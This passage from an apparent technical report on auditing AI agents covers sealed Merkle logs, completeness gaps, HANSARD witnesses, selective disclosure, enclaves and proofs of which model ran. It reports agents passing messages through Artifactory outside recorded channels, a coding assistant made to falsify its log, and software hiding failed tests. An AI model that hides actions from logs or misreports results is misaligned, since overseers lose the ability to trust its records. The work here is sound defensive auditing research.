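Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 layers of pairs, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A hash chain needs much longer proofs because the auditor has to follow every link between the entry and the head. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contains a given event, whereas their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

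An auditor who kept an old root can also use a consistency proof to check that the present log still contains everything the old one did. For example, a log might have had four entries at the auditor's last visit, with root *h*₁₂₃₄, and have eight now. The logger sends *h*₅₆₇₈, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and the other four came after them. If the logger has altered entry 2 since the last visit, it cannot find any value that gives the new root when combined with the old one. Most logs don't exactly double between visits, so the proof usually needs a few more hashes, but it stays short.

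These proofs work only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and require clients to forward the logger's commitments to auditors as soon as they arrive.

The best-known use of this design is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser recognise a genuine website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162, December 2021) describes logs that anyone can audit, both to find wrongly issued certificates and to check that the logs themselves are operating correctly. A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. According to the IETF's draft of July 2021, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one shows that the log is not working properly.

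Browsers were eventually meant to refuse any certificate missing from the logs, so that issuers would have to submit them all. *Right to History* (2026) adapts the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents, but an agent's action can take effect whether or not anyone logs it. A bank could similarly force agents to log their payments by refusing any transfer that arrives without proof of logging.

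### Integrity and completeness

Integrity means that nobody changed what is in a log. Completeness means that nothing is missing that should be there. Suppose the financial advice firm from the earlier example gives the regulator these entries for the minute of the unauthorised transaction:

| Tool call no. | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 10:02:11 | Look up the client's balance |
| 118 | 10:02:14 | Run the policy check |
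| 120 | 10:02:19 | Send the client a confirmation |

If someone removed the transfer before the software computed the root, every hash, signature and inclusion proof would still be valid. The regulator can tell that call 119 is missing only from the gap in the first column, and can then ask the firm for it. Each channel (tool calls, model calls and so on) has its own counter, so the gap also shows what kind of action is missing.

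This works only if the firm does not control the counter. If the firm's software dropped the transfer and then numbered the remaining calls, the confirmation would be call 119 and no gap would appear. The end of the log also needs separate protection. If someone deletes calls 119 and 120, the log ends at 118 and looks complete to the regulator, unless an outsider has already received a later number.

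A gap in a log does not prove concealment either. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found omissions in the records of an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs.

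Designers of agent logs often accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because its recorder can make guarantees only about the events that reach it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades a log's protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log can reach the top level with half its entries missing, although the framework separately measures how many of an agent's actions appear in the record.

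*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better sealing cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with a person's approval. In a second case, it also sent a third without approval, and its operator left that email out of the log. The log, its signatures and its published roots are identical in both cases. An auditor who reads nothing else must therefore reach the same verdict in both, and can't validly certify that a person approved every email. To refute that claim, the auditor needs only one email that the agent verifiably sent and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

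In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log contains three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two records lets the auditor detect the discrepancy, but not yet conclude that the agent broke the rules.

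### HANSARD's witnesses and readiness profile

Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD, published in August 2026, around the problem of the missing entry. The architecture places witnesses, recording components that the agents cannot steer or bypass, at five points:

- **Model call.** What the software sent to the model and what came back.
- **Tool call.** Each use of a database, browser, payment service or other tool.
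- **Message between agents.** The witness must record every message, whatever it contains.
- **Memory write.** Anything an agent saves for later use.
- **Delegation.** One agent handing a task to another.

Each witness numbers the entries in its channel, links them in a hash chain and signs them. It keeps its signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The witnesses continuously post their roots to a public append-only log. If entry 120 arrives without entry 119, the system can raise an alarm at once, perhaps months before anyone opens an investigation.

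Before the agents start work, the deployer seals and publishes a readiness profile. It lists the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that do not. It specifies what the deployer will save for a later replay, which events will trigger an alarm, how long the deployer will keep records and what it will share with other parties. A court can then distinguish evidence the deployer never arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The profile also limits the evidentiary tier, or grade, that any later finding can reach.

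The deployer writes this profile itself, so it may leave out a channel by mistake or on purpose. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that any claim of completeness depends on first listing the channels without witnesses. They describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and report no implementation or test. The best evidence about its ideas comes from simpler systems built by other researchers.

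### Keeping commitments after deleting content

An investigation may begin years after an incident, but few companies want to keep every customer conversation that long. Sardianos and colleagues propose that companies keep the commitments for years and delete the content sooner, after any minimum period set by law. The commitments take up little space. One 32-byte root a minute adds up to about 168 megabytes over ten years.

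To produce an inclusion proof, the prover needs hashes from lower in the tree as well as the roots. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, the hashes of all the entries take up about 34 megabytes, while the entries themselves take up about 537 megabytes if each is 512 bytes long. If the firm has deleted its copy of a conversation but a client still has one, the retained hashes can show whether the client's copy matches the original exactly. If nobody has a copy, the hashes show only that an entry existed at that position.

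*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, can delete content without breaking the chain. Its hashes cover a digest of each entry's content and the decision taken, but not the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the whole chain and see whether the system allowed or refused a particular action. In Crosby and Wallach's approach, the logger instead removes old events under agreed rules and proves that it removed no others.

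The logger can mix a secret random value into each entry before hashing it, then delete that value when it deletes the content. This is meant to stop outsiders from using the retained hashes to guess short or predictable entries.

### False entries, split views and unrecorded actions

Sealing a log does not make its entries true. Dai and colleagues made a coding assistant falsify its own log while it was working. In 14 runs the assistant left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

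Careful reading did not help much in a separate test with 115 altered records. One AI model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records as altered, and 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

A separate ledger was far more effective. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the assistant's control that recorded its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing the ledger with the logs exposed all 28 that had been falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before a new set of runs began, then detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger byte for byte. A deployer cannot alter the provider's copies, but the provider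 may already have deleted them under its retention terms.

The researchers also tested a program that hid failed software tests. It reported to both the model and the log that the tests had passed, so the record of model traffic was false too. But the ledger had separately recorded how the test process ended, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs in which a test failed. This result supports placing witnesses at tool calls as well as model calls, as HANSARD does. However, the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In a real dispute, the provider or the deployer would often run it.

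A dishonest logger can also keep two versions of its log. Suppose a provider gives the regulator the root of one version and the deployer the root of another. Every inclusion proof will verify, because each party checks it against the root it received. The parties will discover the deception only if they compare roots and ask for a consistency proof, which the provider cannot produce. The two signed roots are then evidence against the provider. Crosby and Wallach recommend that auditors exchange the commitments they receive, or that the logger publish them where everyone sees the same ones. HANSARD takes the second approach by keeping a public log of roots.

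Actions outside the recorded channels are the hardest to deal with, because they leave no gap in the numbering. A witness on the official message channel would have recorded none of the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged through Artifactory. A witness at the tool calls could have captured the commands that wrote and read those messages, but an investigator would still have needed to recognise the commands as a conversation. Once the agents could run code on the outside machine on Modal, any program they left running there could have acted without any witness recording it.

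If OpenAI had published roots in July, Hugging Face could check today whether the transcripts OpenAI disclosed are the ones it sealed then. With independently numbered entries, Hugging Face could also see where OpenAI had left something out. Sealed logs would probably not have revealed the intrusion any sooner, since OpenAI already had the transcripts.

### What sealed logging costs

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls for a system that intercepts each tool call and logs it with hashes and signatures. The delay covers the whole interception, including a network round trip, a risk scan and a policy check, so hashing and signing account for only part of it. *Proof of Execution* (2026), *Faramesh* (2026), *AuditWeave* (2026) and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) give timings for smaller parts of the work, though the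 last takes its figure from another system.

| Source | What the timing covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting, checking and logging a tool call | 8.3 ms median, 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile |
| *Proof of Execution* | Sealing a record with a Merkle hash | 0.8 ms |
| *Faramesh* | Recording a decision in a hash-chained log | 0.71 ms median, 3.18 ms at the 95th percentile |
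| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks on a request with one tool call | 0.17 ms average |
| *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Adding an entry to a hash-chained action log | 0.048 ms median |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording a hash-chained event | About 0.022 ms |

The figures are not directly comparable, since they come from different machines and cover different work. Recording an event with *AuditWeave* takes 93 times as long as adding an item to an ordinary list, but one processor core can record about 44,600 events a second. Nian and colleagues put a typical model call at between 1 and 30 seconds, so even their 8.3 milliseconds would lengthen a call by less than one per cent. Most of the figures come from small tests of prototypes, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* did not measure performance under heavy load or with thousands of agents.

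Storage may add more overhead than hashing. At 512 bytes an entry, a run with 1,000 entries produces about half a megabyte of audit records, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. A ledger that keeps the full text needs more space. The ledger Dai and colleagues built had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because it also saved repeated rewrites of the same files. HANSARD would add the overhead of running witnesses at five points, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether a busy commercial service could sustain it.

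## Disclosing part of a record without the rest

In the financial advice example, the regulator wants to know whether a policy check ran before the unauthorised transaction. The firm's log entry for that request also contains the client's account number, her messages and the firm's system prompt, so disclosing it all would reveal far more than the regulator asked for. Selective disclosure means revealing chosen parts or properties of a record while proving that they come from the full sealed record.

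A party may want to reveal one entry, one field of an entry, or the answer to a question about many entries. An inclusion proof is enough for a single entry. Sardianos and colleagues want companies to disclose entries with such proofs only under legal process, and note that a provider can authenticate its log this way without publishing the model that produced it. An inclusion proof requires the complete entry, because blanking out a single word changes the hash, so disclosing only a field or an answer requires other tools.

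### Salted commitments

The firm could hash each field separately and sign the list of hashes, but this doesn't hide short fields, because anyone who has a hash can test guesses against it. A field that says "passed" or "failed" takes at most two guesses. If the client confirmed the transfer with a four-digit code, a laptop can try all 10,000 codes in well under a second.

A salt, a secret random value mixed in before hashing, prevents this. The method has five steps:

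1. When the software writes an entry, it draws a new salt *s*ᵢ for each field.
2. It hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together to get a commitment, *c*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ ‖ *name*ᵢ ‖ *value*ᵢ).
3. It signs the list of commitments and stores the salts and values privately.
4. To disclose one field, the firm sends that field's salt, name and value.
5. The regulator hashes the three together and looks for the result in the signed list.

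If the salt is 128 bits long, an attacker has to try the 10,000 codes with each of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Each field needs its own salt. If the firm used one salt for the whole entry, disclosing the result of the policy check would also reveal the salt, and an attacker could again find the client's code in at most 10,000 guesses.

A firm that loses the salt can no longer open the commitment. A client who kept her own copy of a message could not match it to the log either, so a firm could make its clients' copies useless as evidence by deleting salts. It can avoid suspicion of doing this by giving clients the salts for their own messages when the messages are sent.

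### SD-JWT and SCITT

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, turned salted commitments into a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), known as SD-JWT. They had identity documents in mind. An issuer signs a record with many fields and gives it to a holder, who might show one verifier an address and another a birth date. The verifier checks the issuer's signature, then checks that the hash of each disclosed field is in the signed record. The verifier sees neither the names nor the values of the other fields. The issuer must also shuffle the hashes, and it may add decoys that match no field so that the verifier cannot count the hidden fields.

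If the advice firm both writes and holds a record, the signature proves only that the firm has not changed its own account. SD-JWT would be more useful if the provider signed a record of each request as it answered and gave that record to the firm. The firm could then show the regulator the model version and filter result the provider had reported without revealing the client's text, and it could not alter either value.

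The issuer decides which fields the holder may hide. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting holders hide anything critical to judging whether a record is valid, such as the issuer's name or the expiry date. A format for AI incidents could extend that rule to sequence numbers, times, model versions and the results of safety checks. The holder can also sign the set of fields it discloses, together with the recipient's name and a fresh random number, so that nobody who passes the record on can drop a field unnoticed. *SPICE SD-CWT*, a draft by Prorock, Steele and colleagues (2025), adapts the approach to another token format, CBOR Web Tokens.

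*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines how SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) registers a statement, whatever it contains. A company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its policy, adds it to a ledger that nobody can revise, and issues a receipt. The IETF text compares this to notarisation, and like a notary's stamp, the receipt does not prove that the statement is true. The advice firm could register each day's root, or its HANSARD readiness profile, and later prove that it had done so before the incident.

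Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers still have no standard way to disclose evidence to an outside investigator. SD-JWT could supply the format and SCITT the register, but the companies would still have to agree on which fields to record.

### Finding what two lists have in common

Suppose a second advice firm suspects that the same fraudster has targeted its clients. The two firms want to know whether any payee account appears in both their logs, but neither may show the other its clients' payments. Exchanging even salted hashes would not protect the account numbers. The firms would have to use the same salt to compare hashes, and each could then hash guessed account numbers and look for them in the other's list.

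Private set intersection solves this with a secret number on each side. In one common version, both firms convert each account number *x* into a number *h*(*x*) by the same public rule. The first firm raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime *p*, and sends the results. The second raises these to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own list raised to *b*, which the first firm raises to *a*. An account on both lists gives the same final value, because

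(*h*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ (mod *p*)

As a small example, let *p* = 23, *h*(*x*) = 4, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The first firm computes 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. The second firm computes 18⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3. If the second firm goes first, 4⁵ leaves 12, and the first firm's 12³ also leaves 3. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so neither firm can work out the other's secret power or test guesses without it. The first firm learns which accounts the two have in common and how long the other list is. It can share the matches with the second firm, or the firms can swap roles and repeat the exchange.

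The advice firm and its provider can compare request identifiers in the same way. If the provider has 40,003 requests under the firm's account, and all 40,000 requests in the firm's log match, the firm's log is missing three. They can't tell from this comparison whether the missing requests mattered.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made such a comparison by hand on July 20, when they found that both had evidence of the same storage account. A routine private comparison of suspicious accounts and server names might have connected their investigations sooner, but only if both companies had already listed them. Secrecy would have served no purpose for the stolen credentials, since OpenAI wanted Hugging Face to replace all of them.

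A dishonest participant can fill its list with every plausible account number and learn the other side's whole list from the matches. The parties can cap the length of each list, and an auditor can later check that each identifier came from a sealed log.

### Computing on records that neither side reveals

Many questions require more than comparing lists. The regulator might ask how many clients received advice to buy the fraudulent product after the provider's last update, which requires both the provider's version history and the firm's conversations. The two companies can send these records to a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, that runs an agreed program and releases only the answer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

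Before sending anything, each company needs to know that the enclave is running the agreed program. It finds out through remote attestation, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe in detail:

1. Measure the program. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the query program.
2. Sign the measurement. The chip signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated.
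3. Verify it. Each company checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, compares the hashes with the values it expects, and confirms that the report includes a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
4. Release the data. If everything matches, each company sends its records over a channel tied to the enclave's new key, so that only this enclave can read them.

The expected values are useful only if outsiders can reproduce them. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer of software built from public source code in a way that gives an identical result each time. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and getting a different hash. The chip's firmware is closed, so everyone still has to trust the manufacturer.

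Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that its input was genuine, so the firm could run the right program on a doctored log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has the enclave sign hashes of the inputs along with the result. If the program that answers the regulator's query also computes the log's root, the regulator can compare that root with the one the firm published before the incident.

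A federated query lets an investigator query several companies' records without pooling them. The investigator sends the same program to each company's trust domain, which runs it on its own log and returns only the answer. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, works in roughly this way. According to Trask and colleagues, it evaluates models on private data that never leaves the institution that holds it. A regulator could ask every advice firm that uses the same model how often its assistant recommended the fraudulent product. If firms with unrelated retrieval stores saw the same steering, the model would be a more likely cause than the first firm's documents. Separate queries cannot match entries across logs, so the parties would need to compare request identifiers privately to do that.

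### What the provider could prove about the fraudulent advice

Suppose the provider adds its own standing instructions to every request and filters the model's answers. It regards the instructions and the filter as trade secrets. It has sealed them and its request log, and the regulator has the published roots.

| Question | Method | What the regulator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
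| Did the filter run on the client's request? | One salted field | The recorded result | The client's text and the filter's rules |
| Did the provider's instructions change in those weeks? | Enclave | Yes or no, with the dates of any change | The instructions |
| Would the filter have passed the harmful advice? | Enclave runs the sealed filter on the client's copy | Pass or block | The filter's code |
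| Which requests did the provider and the firm both record? | Private set intersection | The shared identifiers | All other identifiers |
| How many other customers' assistants recommended the product? | Enclave or federated query | A number | Names and conversations |

Two salted commitments to identical instructions look unrelated because their salts differ, so the enclave has to open them and compare the texts to answer the second question.

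The third raises a difficulty for the firm, which has to send a client's text to a program it is not allowed to read. Trask and colleagues suggest that part of a program can stay secret if the enclave confirms that this part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The firm then knows that the filter cannot leak the client's text, even though it does not know how the filter works.

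Some of these answers prove less than they seem to. A search for the product's name in the provider's instructions would miss a sentence that promoted the product without naming it. Testing the filter shows only how it treats that text now, in the configuration tested. The provider still has to prove that the same filter was in use on the day of the incident.

### Tests of enclaves so far

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model provider uploads an encrypted model, the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and code, and the enclave runs the test in a sandbox. The enclave then publishes one overall score with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to compare the enclave with ordinary machines. They measured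 accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version, as did the two ordinary machines without enclaves. The enclave was about as accurate as those machines, so most of the lost accuracy came from compression and a shorter context. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this ratio matches the figure for the ordinary four-core machine. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens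 would have taken 15 hours in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors with their own enclaves.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried such a processor in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. Each side gave the other a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the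 data, run the test and return the result. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test missed its main goal because neither side had put anything confidential at risk.

In 2026 Google DeepMind supplied one of its products, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for two evaluations. AVERI, an organisation that works on independent AI audits, tested it with unpublished prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, reported that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

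The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives more caveats. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as input. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google took part in verifying the enclave as well as owning the model and running the cloud. That may be acceptable between partners who want to keep test questions out of future training data, but a regulator investigating Google could not rely on it.

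It is also unclear how far the method scales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which appeared before the Gemini pilot, said that enclaves had to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier systems. Trask and colleagues reply that the main bottleneck is now legal agreement and code review. But their pilot ran a small model on one graphics processor, and their figure for the computing overhead, under 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, the chip's maker. The largest models need many connected processors, a setup the pilot did not test.

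All of these tests evaluated models, not incident logs. Counting or searching log entries should be easier, because the program doesn't have to load a language model. The delay for human approval would remain, and would probably be longer between companies in a dispute than between volunteers on a call. NIST, the United States standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and hopes the work will inform voluntary standards.

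### Who chooses what to reveal

Under SD-JWT, the holder may disclose none, some or all of the hideable fields. The advice firm could show the regulator that the transaction passed the policy check but hide the limit the check applied. If the firm had set the limit so high that every transaction would pass, the regulator would be misled even though every disclosed field was true.

The best protection is to settle the disclosure rules before anyone knows which facts will be embarrassing. HANSARD's readiness profile sets out in advance what the deployer will share. A contract or common format can also make certain fields, such as the limit in force, permanently visible. The regulator, not the firm, should choose which entries to open, and should do so after the firm has published its root. A deployer could promise very little in its profile, but clients and regulators would know this from the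 start.

Some features that protect privacy in an identity document hinder an investigation. If the firm's records contain decoy hashes, the firm can claim that any hash it does not want to open is a decoy. SD-JWT also lets an issuer place fields inside a hidden group, which conceals their existence until the holder opens the group. An incident format should either exclude both features or openly state the number of real fields.

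A party can also choose which questions to answer. In OpenMined's system, both sides must approve a program before it runs, and whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so a provider could refuse an awkward query. The parties can agree on standard queries in advance and log every refusal, but the regulator needs legal power to compel an answer.

### What leaks anyway

A record can reveal information even when its fields are hidden. The size and timing of entries may show when a client was active, and a private comparison reveals the length of a list. Two recipients of the same SD-JWT can tell that they hold the same record, even if neither has seen any of its fields, because the signature and hashes are identical. Fett and colleagues recommend issuing several copies, each with new salts and keys and with rounded or slightly randomised times. These changes make matching harder for the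 investigator, who may want to know that a record from the provider and a record from the firm describe the same request. The company could give linkable copies only to the investigator.

Repeated questions can reveal information about one person. If 41 clients received the fraudulent advice, and the answer falls to 40 when the query leaves out a particular client, that client received it. The program can refuse to report on small groups, limit the number of overlapping questions, or add a little random noise to each count. A noisy count is good enough for estimating how many clients were affected, but useless for deciding whether a particular transaction happened.

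Prompts are harder to protect because clients write whatever they like in them. A single message may contain a name, an account number and the sentence that matters to the investigation. If the firm seals the message as one field, it can reveal only all of it or none. It therefore has to divide the text before sealing it, with separate fields for the system prompt, each retrieved passage and each client message, and smaller fields for any personal details its software can recognise. Where the software misses something, the firm can keep the text in an enclave and release only the answer to a question about it. Fett and colleagues warn that signed personal data does more damage if leaked, because anyone can verify that it is genuine. They advise recipients to delete it after checking it, with an exception for legal audit requirements, which an investigator would usually need.

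### If the hardware fails

An enclave cannot protect its contents if someone extracts the manufacturer's secrets or finds a flaw in the chip. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of published attacks, including some that infer data from side effects of the computation and some that interfere with memory. Once a flaw is known, users can refuse attestation reports from the affected versions, which prevents new disclosures but cannot recover secrets that have already leaked. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between processors may also reveal something about the model, a problem the 2024 pilot left for later research.

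The parties can run the same query on enclaves from two manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat both to produce a matching false answer. But the secrets would leak if either enclave failed. Duplicate runs therefore suit queries whose inputs are not very sensitive, such as lists of version numbers and check results, but are a poor choice for queries on a provider's weights.

A successful attack would harm the secrets more than the evidence, because the sealed log would still exist and its root dates from before the incident. If the enclave's answer is later discredited, an expert trusted by both sides can rerun the query on the original entries, as long as the companies have kept them.

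## Proving which model was running

A sealed and complete log can still name the wrong model. The provider's own software writes the name and version number in each entry, and one name can cover several models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. It can also send requests to another variant when the usual one is overloaded.

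Faults have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference copy.

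Asking a model to identify itself does not help much. Cai and colleagues told three models in a system prompt that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Without that prompt, models correctly stated their size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time.

### What an attestation has to bind

Model version attestation has to cover more than the model and its configuration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include the retrieval state, the serving context and a timestamp. They note that the EU's AI Act points towards such a mechanism without defining one. For the advice firm's assistant, the record would need these parts:

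| Part | What the record fixes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the files at the precision in use, with any fine-tuned additions | A rounded or retrained copy can carry the same name |
| Configuration | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed and serving software | The same weights can behave differently |
| System prompt | The provider's instructions and the firm's | Either company may have changed its part |
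| Retrieved content | The passages in that request | The retrieval store changes |
| Time | A date that outsiders can check | The provider could otherwise write the record later |

The provider could combine them, together with the answer, in one signed value:

*r* = Sign(*k*, *H*(weights) ‖ *H*(configuration) ‖ *c*(context) ‖ *c*(answer) ‖ *t*)

Here *k* is the signing key, *c* is a salted commitment and *t* is the time. The context is all the text given to the model, including the system prompt and the retrieved passages. The provider can commit to that text without knowing which document a passage came from. If the firm has the salt and a copy of the text, it can later open the commitment and match each passage to a document in its own store.

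The signature proves only that the provider made this claim. An investigator also needs evidence that the weights with that hash produced the answer.

### Protected hardware

The provider can publish a hash of its weights and run the model in a trusted execution environment. The program inside hashes the weights as it loads them, checks the result against the published value and signs a record with every answer. Remote attestation lets the firm verify that the environment is running this program.

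Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Output fell by about 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15 per cent with a single request. The wait for the first token grew by 9 to 16 per cent. A commercial server handles many requests at once, so the 3 per cent figure is more relevant, at least for a model small enough to fit on one processor.

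Outsiders learn the hash and the date it changes, but nothing about the weights. Providers would be unable to update a model without outsiders noticing, which some may see as a drawback. Cai and colleagues consider provider adoption the main obstacle.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's claimed protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more in an investigation than in ordinary use, because the party under investigation may own the building that houses the machine and so have physical access to it.

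Such a record must be made at the time of the event, though anyone can check it years later. It must also be tied to the disputed request, because a provider might use protected hardware for some customers and ordinary servers for others. In the Hugging Face case, signed records for each step would have let outsiders without access to either model check OpenAI's statement that exactly two models took part.

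### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a language model is a long calculation with fixed steps, so a provider can prove mathematically that it carried out those steps. The proof replaces trust in hardware. It establishes this statement about a request *x* and an output *y*:

There are weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *c* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

The function *f* is the model's calculation, and *c* is the commitment the provider published earlier. The verifier sees *c*, the output and the proof, but not *W*. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. However, the verifier normally has to know *f*, including the number and size of the model's layers, which some providers keep secret.

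*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. The provider runs the model normally and hashes the values that pass from each layer to the next. It then proves for every layer that the incoming values and the committed weights produce the outgoing values. The verifier compares *c* with the commitment announced for that model, then checks all the layer proofs. The proofs are independent, so many machines can produce them in parallel.

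Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), but producing one takes far longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a larger model. *Sable* (2026) reports a much faster method.

| Model | Proving time | Conditions |
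|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 73 s | 4 tokens of context, 32 processor threads (*Bits Under ZK-LLM*) |
| Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 s | One complete run of zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) |
| Llama-2-13B, 13 billion | 803 s | One pass with zkLLM (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 0.015 to 0.024 s per token | Calculated from the rate in *Sable*; not zero-knowledge |

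The systems in the table ran on different machines and prove slightly different things, so the table doesn't measure progress. *Sable* attributes part of its advantage over zkLLM to a faster graphics processor, and its proofs do not yet guarantee that the weights stay hidden. It also cites FlashProve, which hides the weights and is about as efficient per active parameter and token on a larger model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that the best system for proving whole generated texts processes 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine.

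zkLLM would probably need closer to minutes than to weeks to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, since a model can process a finished text in one pass. The rate that *Sable* gives for zkLLM implies that the 803 seconds in the table cover about that many tokens. An older estimate of about 23 days, from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) and repeated by Karvonen and colleagues, assumes a separate proof for every token.

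Proving every answer would still be impractical for a provider, but an investigator needs proofs only for the disputed ones. At *Sable*'s rate, proving a request and answer totaling 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 24 seconds. Agents' transcripts can be far longer, and each token takes longer to prove in a longer transcript because the model compares it with the earlier ones.

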